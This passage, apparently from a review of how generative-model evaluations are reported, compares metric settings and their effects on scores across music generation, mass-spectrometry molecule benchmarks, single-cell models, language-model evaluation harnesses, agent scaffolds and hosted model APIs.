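| VERSA | Sampling rate for each metric; one format for recording settings | Metric, network and reference set |

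VERSA users write their choices in a configuration file, which could serve as a signature if they published it with their scores. The file might not capture everything, however, because Shi and colleagues modified copies of other developers' packages to remove strict version requirements, which makes installation easier. They added numerical tests to check the copies, but COMET's history suggests that authors should still report the version of VERSA.

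### Metrics and models in 2025 and 2026

The name "FAD" still covers several calculations. *AudioGAR* (2026) uses the name for scores computed from VGGish embeddings, and calls the same formula "FD" when the embeddings come from PANNs, another sound classifier. *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization* (2026) reports FAD with CLAP. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) also uses a version of CLAP, but compares separate instrument tracks with real ones from held-out songs. Each paper's scores can be used to compare its own systems, but not to compare them with systems in the other two papers. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about published FAD scores in general, and adds that FAD correlates weakly with listeners' preferences for modern text-to-music systems.

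Better reporting takes only a few sentences. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025), a study of regional bias in generated music, names its three networks and the exact CLAP checkpoint, and reports averaging 10-second windows taken one second apart.

The main alternative to FAD is the Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), from 2025. It uses the same kind of distance that CMMD uses for images, and so avoids FAD's bias with few samples. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) reports that KAD agrees with human preferences better than FAD does. However, *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) cites work by Biswas and Villemoes in which FAD matched listeners' ratings of compressed audio better than a kernel distance did.

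An unbiased score can still miss real differences when samples are small. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski took two samples of 780 embeddings from the same collection, altered one in a known way, and checked whether KAD's default setting detected the change. It detected a small shift of the average in all 20 runs. They also tested a rotation, which changes how the features vary together but keeps the average and the overall spread. On music and audio embeddings, KAD detected the rotation in only 1 to 4 of 20 runs. The Fréchet distance detected it in 10 to 20 runs but sometimes missed the shift.

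KAD's weakness comes partly from its default setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, which is based on the median distance between embeddings. A setting that made similarity fall much faster detected the rotation in at least 18 of 20 runs. On image embeddings, the default also detected the rotation every time with 10,000 samples, but few music test sets are that large. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend that authors report the sample size and which kinds of change their settings can detect at that size. They didn't test whether listeners would notice the rotations, so a more sensitive setting may not rank music models better.

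Some newer metrics need no reference recordings. *InvFlowFD* (2026) introduces one, and *MuQ-Eval* (2026) introduces an open-source model that scores each clip separately. Such metrics don't depend on YouTube clips that may disappear, and scores for single clips allow paired significance tests, which one FAD score per system doesn't. But as with COMET, authors who use a trained model to score music need to name the checkpoint, and developers can optimise their systems towards it.

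Researchers now have more music models they can run themselves. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) compares its system with MusicGen, Stable Audio Open and Google's Magenta RealTime, all of which have downloadable weights. Stability AI released Stable Audio 3 with open weights on 20 May 2026, according to Dubspot's *Stable Audio 3 Is Stability AI's Most Useful Audio Release Yet* (2026). Stable Audio 3 generates tracks of up to six minutes, but no vocals. Suno and other popular services that generate whole songs with singing run their models on their own servers.

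Unreleased research models also remain a problem. *MuseControlLite* (2025) names three music models that its authors couldn't use as baselines because the code wasn't public. For a fourth, an extension of Stable Audio Open, they used the same metrics and dataset as the original paper so that the results would be comparable. This is the best option when a model is private, but it depends on the original paper describing its evaluation fully.

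Commercial music services, like online translation services, can change at any time. Agostinelli and colleagues reported using Mubert in December 2022 and January 2023, but knowing the dates doesn't let anyone repeat the comparison. Others could rescore it only if the clips were published, which the service's terms may not allow.

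## Generated molecules and cell profiles: metric settings in scientific benchmarks

Music researchers often cannot get competing models or the reference recordings. Chemists who train models to identify unknown molecules have had better access since 2024, when a large group of researchers released MassSpecGym, a public benchmark with fixed test data and scoring code. Many of these chemists also publish their models and reuse one another's software, but their scores have still been hard to compare, partly because of that software.

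### Guessing a molecule from its fragments

A tandem mass spectrometer breaks molecules into pieces and records the masses of the pieces. Chemists use the resulting spectrum to identify a substance in a sample such as blood or river water. The MassSpecGym benchmark contains about 231,000 spectra of 29,000 molecules, and 17,556 of the spectra form the test set. In the task for generative models, a model receives a spectrum, and in one version also the chemical formula, and proposes a structure. In other tasks, the model picks the right molecule from a list or predicts a molecule's spectrum.

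MassSpecGym scores proposed structures with three metrics. The strictest is exact match, which compares InChIKeys, 27-character codes computed from the structures. The first 14 characters of an InChIKey depend only on which atoms are bonded to which, and the rest mostly covers stereochemistry, the arrangement of the atoms in space. Mass spectra can rarely distinguish molecules that differ only in stereochemistry, such as mirror images, so MassSpecGym compares only the first 14 characters.

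Tanimoto similarity gives partial credit by comparing molecular fingerprints, which are rows of bits in which each bit stands for small pieces of structure that a molecule may contain. The similarity is the number of bits set to 1 in both fingerprints divided by the number set to 1 in at least one of them. The usual type, the Morgan fingerprint, records the surroundings of every atom up to a chosen radius, measured in bonds.

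If the proposed molecule and the true one have 14 bits each at radius 2 and share 12, then 14 + 14 − 12 = 16 bits occur in at least one of them, and the similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. Radius 3 adds larger pieces, and more of these include the place where the molecules differ. If each molecule now has 27 bits and they share 18, the similarity for the same guess is 18/36, or 0.5. Shorter fingerprints also tend to give slightly higher similarities, because software maps all possible pieces to a fixed number of bits and unrelated pieces sometimes end up on the same bit.

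The third metric, the MCES distance, treats molecules as graphs, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. MCES stands for maximum common edge subgraph, the largest set of bonds that fits into both molecules. The distance counts the bonds left over:

distance = bonds in the first + bonds in the second − 2 × bonds in common

Two molecules with 20 and 18 bonds that have 15 in common are 20 + 18 − 2 × 15 = 8 apart, and a lower distance is better. Finding the largest common part can take extremely long, so the usual program tries to compute the exact distance only below a threshold. For pairs further apart, it returns a quick lower estimate.

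### One set of predictions, several scores

In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) audited the papers from the benchmark's first year and found evaluation problems in at least 17 of the 26 that reported benchmark results. Some models had seen test molecules or close relatives of them in training, and some exploited quirks in the test data. Other problems came from bugs and from projects computing the same metrics differently.

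Projects differed in whether they compared the whole InChIKey or only its first part, in the radius and length of the fingerprint, and in the settings of the MCES program. Few documented these choices consistently. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues took fixed sets of predictions and changed only the metric settings. The table shows scores for the first-ranked predictions of two diffusion models that generate molecules, FRIGID and the older DiffMS, both of which were given the molecular formula.

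| Metric and setting | FRIGID | DiffMS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, first 14 characters (standard) | 9.05% | 2.46% |
| Exact match, whole InChIKey | 4.97% | 2.46% |
| Tanimoto, radius 2, 1,024 bits | 0.397 | 0.297 |
| Tanimoto, radius 2, 2,048 bits (standard) | 0.387 | 0.286 |
| Tanimoto, radius 3, 2,048 bits | 0.326 | 0.221 |
| Tanimoto, radius 3, 4,096 bits | 0.319 | 0.214 |
| MCES, threshold 15, stronger estimate (standard) | 12.60 | 16.02 |
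| MCES, threshold 15, ordinary estimate | 12.56 | 15.87 |
| MCES, threshold 100 | 37.99 | 21.21 |

Comparing the whole InChIKey almost halves FRIGID's accuracy and leaves DiffMS's unchanged. Raising the MCES threshold from 15 to 100 reverses the ranking, moving FRIGID from more than 3 points ahead to almost 17 behind. With the higher threshold, the program tries to measure very bad guesses exactly instead of returning a low estimate, so they count for more. The time limit may also contribute, since the solver can run out of time on large molecules. FRIGID's 37.99 at the higher threshold would look worse than chance next to the 21.11 of a published baseline that generates molecules at random, yet a careful researcher might well choose that threshold because it sounds more accurate.

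Copying scores from earlier papers makes such mismatches likely. *MS-BART* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took its baseline scores on MassSpecGym from earlier papers. Its table marks MS-BART's MCES distance of 16.47 as the best, ahead of DiffMS's 18.45. When Liu and colleagues scored DiffMS's predictions with the standard settings, they got 16.02, which would put DiffMS slightly ahead. Han and colleagues do not give the program settings in their description of the metric, so MS-BART's own score might also change under the standard settings. The distances of 45.55 and 33.19 that they list for two older methods reappear in a later paper, *De Novo Molecular Generation from Mass Spectra via Many-Body Enhanced Diffusion* (2026).

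Han and colleagues also compared the whole InChIKey in their main table and moved the results for the first part to an appendix. They gave a different explanation for why MS-BART trailed DiffMS on exact matches. They had removed molecules similar to the test set from their pretraining data, while DiffMS's developers had removed only the test and validation molecules. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this by training the same decoder on differently filtered data. With 2.5 million training molecules, accuracy fell from 7.95% to 6.41% when they also excluded molecules closely related to the test molecules. With 50 million, it fell only from 9.50% to 8.99%. Such filtering can therefore explain part of a gap between two models, but it changed accuracy less than the choice of InChIKey did for FRIGID.

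### Errors that travel with reused code

Many models for this task use an encoder to predict the fingerprint from the spectrum and a decoder to turn the fingerprint into a molecule. Most teams work on the decoder and reuse an existing encoder, MIST.

MIST's published code contained a mistake that appeared only when it processed several spectra at once. Spectra have different numbers of peaks, so the software adds empty entries, called padding, to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. The network should ignore the padding, so programmers normally add minus infinity to its attention scores, which reduces its weight to zero. The MIST code added 1 instead. Because the network exponentiates these scores, the padding got about 2.7 times the weight it would have had with no adjustment. MIST's developers had tested the code on one spectrum at a time, where there is no padding.

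A further problem is that the accuracy of one widely reused MIST checkpoint, released with DiffMS, depends on how many spectra it processes at a time, and nobody has fully explained why. *One Small Step with Fingerprints, One Giant Leap* combined MIST with a decoder called MolForge and reported a tenfold improvement over earlier methods, with 31% of first guesses correct. Liu and colleagues got 31.75% when the checkpoint processed 24 spectra at a time, but only 10.73% when it processed them one by one. The average similarity between the predicted and true fingerprints also fell, from 0.812 to 0.457.

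The published number was reproducible, but it depended on the batch size, which normally affects only speed and which hardly any paper would report as an evaluation setting. Liu and colleagues write that the pattern looks like leaked test data, but they could not recreate it by following the documented training recipe.

The abstract of *FRIGID* reports more than 18% accuracy on MassSpecGym, but the audit, which shares several authors with the paper, revises this to 9.05%. The new figure uses a retrained encoder and includes 474 test spectra that an earlier evaluation had left out because MIST could not represent their atoms. Those spectra make up less than 3% of the test set, so leaving them out can account for only about half a percentage point of the drop.

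Several generators of three-dimensional molecules have been evaluated with a faulty version of molecule stability, the share of generated molecules in which every atom has a plausible number of bonds. In a ring such as benzene, each ring bond counts as 1.5, so a carbon atom with two ring bonds and one hydrogen has 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4, as carbon should. According to *GEOM-Drugs Revisited* (2025), the code of MiDi, an early model of this kind, rounded each ring bond to 1 and got 3. MiDi's table of permitted values seems to come from the same calculation, so it allowed an uncharged carbon with only three bonds. Molecules with a missing bond could then pass, which inflated the scores. Developers of at least four later models, including EQGAT-Diff and FlowMol, reused the faulty code.

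Researchers can catch some of these errors by scoring data they know to be good. *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* (2026) ran a stability check on the reference molecules of GEOM-Drugs, the dataset these generators are trained on. All of the molecules are valid, but only 88.2% passed. One reason is that the software infers bonds from the positions of the atoms and often fails to recognise charged molecules. A generator that matched the dataset perfectly would score about 88%, so a model that scores 95% is not necessarily better.

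### Repairing the benchmark

MassSpecGym's data also contained a fault. In one task, a model picks the correct molecule from a list written in SMILES, a text notation that allows several spellings of one structure. The correct answers had kept the spelling of their source databases, but the benchmark's developers had passed all the wrong candidates through the same chemistry library, RDKit. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the spelling alone, not the spectrum, and it ranked the correct molecule first 99.66% of the time. After they put all the molecules through RDKit, the figure was 8.2%.

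They fixed this in MassSpecGym 1.5, together with the MIST error. The new version includes reference code for every metric, with the standard settings in the table, and retrained checkpoints of several shared components. Liu and colleagues also specify the version of the MCES program and its five-second time limit, and ask for confidence intervals. They report that their corrections changed the scores of molecule generators a lot but did not substantially change the order of the methods. This supports the earlier ranking, but not the comparisons in papers that combined old and new scores.

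A remaining weakness is that ranking the candidates in the default order of PubChem, a public database of molecules, puts the right one first in 49.98% of cases without using the spectrum. Molecules that chemists have measured tend to be well known, and PubChem lists well-known molecules early. A model could also learn to favour well-known molecules.

Researchers now submit results to the leaderboard with code and a form describing the training data and evaluation settings. A script, assisted by a language model, checks each submission for the errors found in the audit, and a human maintainer decides whether to accept it. The maintainers' guide calls for an explanation if a rerun differs from the submitted score by more than half a percentage point, but a missing checkpoint is not grounds for rejection.

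This takes considerably more work than publishing a scoring script, and the audit shows why it is needed. Everyone who adopts a common tool also adopts its errors, as happened with the defective ROUGE packages, and the errors are harder to notice because all the scores agree. Someone has to test the tool against known cases and publish corrections. Several of the benchmark's developers did so here, with researchers who had built some of the affected models.

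Authors still have to copy published scores for some methods. *MS-AGG* (2026), a November paper on picking molecules from lists, matches molecules by the first part of the InChIKey, as the standard requires, and copies the published score for the JESTR method. It discloses that this score covers 17,368 test spectra instead of 17,556. The missing spectra could change JESTR's share of correct answers by at most about one percentage point, so readers can judge whether the difference matters.

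### "Wasserstein distance" in single-cell biology

Biologists who model cells have no shared benchmark as well established as MassSpecGym. Their models generate gene expression profiles, which record how active each of several thousand genes is in a single cell. A typical task is to predict how a drug or genetic alteration changes a population of cells. As with FID, researchers compare a set of generated profiles with a set of real ones.

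Many evaluations of generated cell profiles use the Wasserstein distance. It matches generated cells with real ones so that the average distance between them is as small as possible, and reports that average. (FID is the square of one version of this distance between two Gaussians.) Rubbi, Di Francesco and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models*, surveyed 12 influential methods and found that no two used identical evaluation protocols. Some researchers use "Wasserstein distance" to mean the average of distances computed separately for each gene. Others compare whole profiles with a fast approximation, or compute the distance exactly on a subset of the cells.

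The eight surveyed methods with a Wasserstein score also compute it in different spaces. Principal component analysis compresses thousands of genes into a few combinations that capture most of the variation between cells. One method used 30 of these components, five used 50, one used 100, and one used the genes directly. Adding components can only increase the distance between two cells, so the scores depend heavily on how many are used. Rubbi and colleagues scored the same generated cells in four ways.

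| Space | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| 25 components | 17.2 |
| 50 components | 33.6 |
| 100 components | 53.8 |
| 2,000 genes | 104.3 |

The largest score is six times the smallest. The paper's text attributes the 17.2 to 50 components, but the table lists 25, which shows how easily a score can be paired with the wrong setting. Rubbi and colleagues tested only one model, so the experiment shows that scores from different spaces are not comparable, but it does not show whether the choice of space would change a ranking.

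Another common score is the correlation between predicted and real gene activity. Most genes hardly respond to a drug, so a model that predicts no change can still get a high correlation. Researchers therefore often restrict the score to the genes that respond most, but they select those genes in different ways. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.614 for the 20 most responsive genes, 0.594 for the top 100 and 0.506 for genes that passed a strict significance threshold.

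Rubbi and colleagues propose a Python package, GGE, in which users specify the space, the number of components and the rule for choosing genes. GGE subtracts the activity of untreated cells before computing correlations, so the correlations measure only how well a model predicts the change. It scores each combination of cell type and treatment separately. Rubbi and colleagues recommend 50 components for the main distance and a second evaluation on the responsive genes. Users still have to report how they normalised the data, because GGE uses the profiles as supplied.

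The Arc Institute had already released a package called cell-eval, which bundles metrics and settings into profiles. Rubbi and colleagues object that the profiles hide these choices from users. But groups that run the same profile use the same settings, while GGE users can choose different spaces and get scores that are no more comparable than before. SacreBLEU combined fixed defaults with a printed record of the settings, and that combination would probably suit cell biology better than either package's approach alone. The comparison between GGE and cell-eval covers only their design. Nobody seems to have run both on the same cells, which would be the simplest way to find errors in either before other groups build on them.

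## Language model benchmarks and evaluation harnesses

Many language model benchmarks have a fixed list of questions with known answers, and the score is the share that a model gets right. Because a language model only continues a text, researchers use programs called evaluation harnesses to turn each question into a text and the model's continuation into an answer. Harnesses do this in different ways, which complicates standardisation, even though these benchmarks look easier to standardise than metrics for generated molecules or cells.

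### One question, several ways to mark it

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. One question is about how glucose gets into muscle cells. The correct answer is option A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option B is "only in the presence of insulin".

A harness puts a multiple-choice question and its lettered options into a prompt that ends with "Answer:". It usually puts five solved questions first to make the model more likely to reply with a letter. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the wording of the prompt and on the number and order of the solved questions, so the same model can favour different answers in two harnesses.

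Harnesses can also score the same probabilities differently. Suppose the model's most likely next token for the glucose question is "The", with a probability of 0.30, and the options have the following invented numbers.

| Option | Letter | Rest of the option, given the letter | Whole option | Tokens | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 12 | −0.18 |
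| B | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 9 | −0.22 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 7 | −0.36 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 11 | −0.34 |

MMLU's original code compares only the probabilities of the four letters. A has the highest, so the model gets the point. In early 2023, the harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, compared the probabilities of the whole options instead. B then has the highest, because the model gives the rest of B a higher probability than a name like GLUT4, so the model gets no point. Dividing the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens, to avoid penalising long options, would put A first again. HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, checks the text that the model generates, which would begin with "The" and be marked wrong.

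None of these rules is clearly the best. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* points out that comparing the four letters may help weak models too much, since it hides replies that aren't letters. The comparison also requires the model's probabilities, which companies that offer models only as a service don't always reveal.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models scored with EleutherAI's harness. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, then the top-ranked model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Meta had scored the model with an adapted version of MMLU's original code.

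Hugging Face ran eight models through the original code, HELM and EleutherAI's harness. The prompts were nearly the same, except that EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and put "Choices:" before the options, and the original code's left out "Question:". The scores are percentages, and guessing would give 25.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
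| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Scores from the original code and HELM differ by at most 2.4 points. EleutherAI's harness scores the best model almost 15 points lower and the worst almost 10 points higher, and it ranks Falcon 40B first instead of LLaMA 65B. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scoring method, though the scoring method seems the more likely cause of gaps this large.

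Someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA 65B and scored it with EleutherAI's harness would have got 48.8, compared that score with Meta's published figure, and concluded that the training had failed.

Contributors to EleutherAI's harness then changed its MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. An MMLU score from this harness is therefore ambiguous unless the author gives the version. The same is true of ROUGE scores from the package that began to apply stemming by default.

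In 2024, Hugging Face announced a second version of the leaderboard in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, because of problems that no harness could fix. Models had reached baseline human performance on MMLU and other tests, and some showed signs of having trained on the test questions. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, the new version used six harder benchmarks, again with EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models for the leaderboard, which it now lists among its archived projects.

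Developers also continued to choose their own prompts when reporting their models' MMLU scores. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, gives Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. HELM's MMLU ranking uses the same simple prompt for every model, and the centre publishes every prompt and answer.

### What the harnesses fix and record

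HELM prescribes both the benchmarks and how to run each one. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness lets users choose the benchmarks. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by the harness's developers, explains that each task has a default configuration based on common practice, which users can change. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework for building tests. Users combine a dataset, a series of steps for the model and a scoring rule, so two Inspect tests with the same benchmark name can differ in any or all of these parts.

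All three write detailed logs, and *Every Eval Ever* documents their contents because its developers wrote converters for them.

| Harness | What the logs record | What may be missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Prompts, answers, scores for each question, generation settings, times of requests | The service that ran the model, if the run did not name one |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Its own version, task settings, number of solved examples; answers and hashes of each question and prompt if the user saves them | The program that ran the model, which the converter infers from the type of model |
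| Inspect | Package versions, task settings, tools, limits, every message | Whatever a hosted service does internally |

The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can affect the score. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models for the languages of Spain and others, gives the seed and the versions of two libraries used with EleutherAI's harness. The Salamandra team avoided vLLM, a fast inference engine, because the harness's developers warn that scores vary with it and the team had seen this variation themselves.

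Even standard harnesses can use one name for different quantities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The script that came with GPTQ, a method for compressing models, takes the model's total loss on the text and computes

perplexity = exp(total loss / number of tokens)

whereas EleutherAI's harness divides by the number of words. On the WikiText collection, Llama 2 7B scores 5.47 with GPTQ's script and 8.79 with the harness, and OPT 6.7B scores 10.86 and 12.29. The total loss is the same in both calculations. Llama 2's tokeniser splits words into more pieces than OPT's, so Llama 2's perplexity is half of OPT's by one definition and about 70% of it by the other.

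### A common format and a rerun of HELM

*Every Eval Ever* proposes a format with four blocks of information about a run: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores with an explanation of the metric. An optional second file holds the prompt, answer and score for each question. By May 2026, the project's database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models.

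Its maintainers accept incomplete records and never overwrite an accepted one. If two results conflict, they keep both, so the records can include LLaMA 65B's scores of 63.7 and 48.8, each with the name of its harness.

A shared format can't supply information that was never recorded. In about 98% of the database's rows, the service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. Most rows come from papers, which may distort the total, but even when each of the 31 source formats counts equally, on average only 27% of a format's rows name the service and 23% give the temperature.

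Runs with item-level records allow a closer check. In the rerun of three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks, the researchers matched questions by a hash of the prompt and the correct answer and compared the scores one by one. This worked for 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two product descriptions refer to the same item.

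For Entity-Matching, HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws 1,000 of them with a fixed seed. The official run and the rerun used the same files, recipe and seed, but had no questions in common. An update to pandas, a Python library for handling tables, had changed the order of the rows, so the same random draw picked different pairs. Because HELM numbers questions by position, all 1,000 question numbers still matched, and comparing the runs by number would have paired unrelated questions without any warning.

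The largest mismatch among the other 39 combinations came from the Pythia model's empty official answers on a reasoning benchmark. HELM ends each reply at the first line break. The official run used a hosted service, Together.ai, where every reply began with a line break, so nothing was left. The rerun used Hugging Face's library on a local machine, where the replies weren't empty. Both runs used temperature 0 and the same output limit, so comparing those settings would not have revealed the difference.

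On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for all three models. Here HELM uses a temperature of 1.0, so the answers are partly random. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92%, when p is 0.04. Questions differ in difficulty, which raises the agreement somewhat. Perfect agreement is therefore the wrong standard for a test with random sampling. A few other small differences remained, mainly for Pythia. The researchers suspect the software that ran the model but couldn't confirm it.

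### Agents, tools and limits

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software around the model controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it must stop. Many papers also call this software a harness, but "scaffold" avoids confusion with the evaluation harness. Benchmark tables often name only the model, even though the scaffold also affects the score.

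Results in the *Every Eval Ever* database show how much the scaffold can matter on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The newer model leads the older one by more than 35 points with Claude Code but trails it by 9 with CORE-Agent. The 9-point gap is only four of the benchmark's 45 tasks and could be chance.

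Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected more such cases in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with a scaffold made for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with one shared scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code instead. They argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does.

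*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a controlled experiment, which ran three downloadable models on the same 642 tasks with three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and kills any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such cap. Every attempt had a 50-minute limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

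| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scaffold had little effect on success for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but for Inkling the best and worst scaffolds differed by 7.5 points. Across all runs, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million with Pi.

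The two findings are compatible. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly everything on this benchmark, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help or hurt. The three scaffolds also all suit programming, while the 34-point gap came from comparing a specialised scaffold with a general one. Zhang and colleagues also drew on published cases, which probably overrepresent large effects. The evidence supports naming the scaffold in every table, but not the claim that the scaffold usually matters more than the model.

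Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what this means for rankings. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

where M is the variance between models that persists under all conditions, T is the variance from some models suiting some tasks better, S is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and E is everything else. The benchmark uses t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term but leaves S/s unchanged. If S is as large as M and everyone uses one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 0.5 however many tasks the benchmark has. With four scaffolds, the limit is 0.8.

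On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold (agent software). For rankings of the models themselves, reliability was between 0.15 and 0.84, and even unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. Most of these benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates for single benchmarks are rough. Still, the result supports the practice of the research group Epoch AI, which reports results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, for each combination of model and scaffold.

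Step limits can change a score as much as tools can. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 12.8% of tasks with 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 rarely used all 20 steps and gained less than 2 points from higher limits. A 20-step limit therefore underrates Gemini relative to the Claude models, and readers can't tell if a paper omits the limit. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that most failures in its tests ended when the agent hit a limit set by the scaffold, and recommends publishing the limits and how often agents hit them.

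Experiments on step and token limits also need repeated runs. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) varied these limits for two models on 30 problems. In the first round, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 21 problems with the standard limits, fewer than with any other setting. With two more seeds, it solved 27 both times under the standard limits. Most of the apparent effect of the limits was variation between runs, although the model's host had also moved it to another computing cluster in the meantime.

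The computer an agent runs on is another hidden setting. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of the tasks failed for technical reasons, often because a brief peak in memory use ended the run. Tripling the allowance cut these failures to 2.1% without significantly changing the share of tasks solved. With no limits, that share was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest limits, partly because the model could install large libraries and run heavier tests. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

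Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both the resources guaranteed to each run and the level of resource use at which the system ends it. Terminal-Bench adopted this method to set the time, memory and processors for each task in version 4.0. Anthropic also recommends that readers distrust leads below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

The tasks also change between versions. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the repairs as version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, while the ranking stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.958). An agent that scores 60 on version 2.0 might therefore be better than one that scores 65 on version 2.1.

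### Models offered only as services

Researchers who test a hosted model send requests to a company's servers, and the company can change what runs there. A well-known 2023 study found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially within months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) objects that the study compared versions OpenAI had openly labelled as different. The study is therefore weak evidence of secret changes, but it still shows why "GPT-4" is too vague a name for a results table.

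Some companies include a date in a model's name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, while others use undated names such as `gemini-2.5-pro`. Inspect's logs can help identify the version, because they may record both the name the user requested and the one the server returned. For example, a request for `gpt-4o-mini` can come back labelled `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`.

A dated name doesn't guarantee that nothing else has changed, so several groups monitor hosted models from outside. One project, DailyBench, ran a small set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Newer methods are cheaper. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly sends the same ordinary prompts and tests whether the distribution of replies has changed. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection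 in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the first word of each reply, and detected changes in some hosted models within 23 days. These methods can show when a model changed, but they can't restore the earlier version or one the company has withdrawn.

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token. Rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server processes together, and a tiny error can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that one such reversal can change the rest of the reply, and that the effect is largest for models that reason at length before answering. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0.

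*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical requests at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Different wording often leaves the answer correct, so the effect on scores varies. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), Atil and colleagues tested five models on eight tasks under settings meant to be deterministic and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. But in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded about 96% of the time in each of three identical runs, although its users can't set the temperature.

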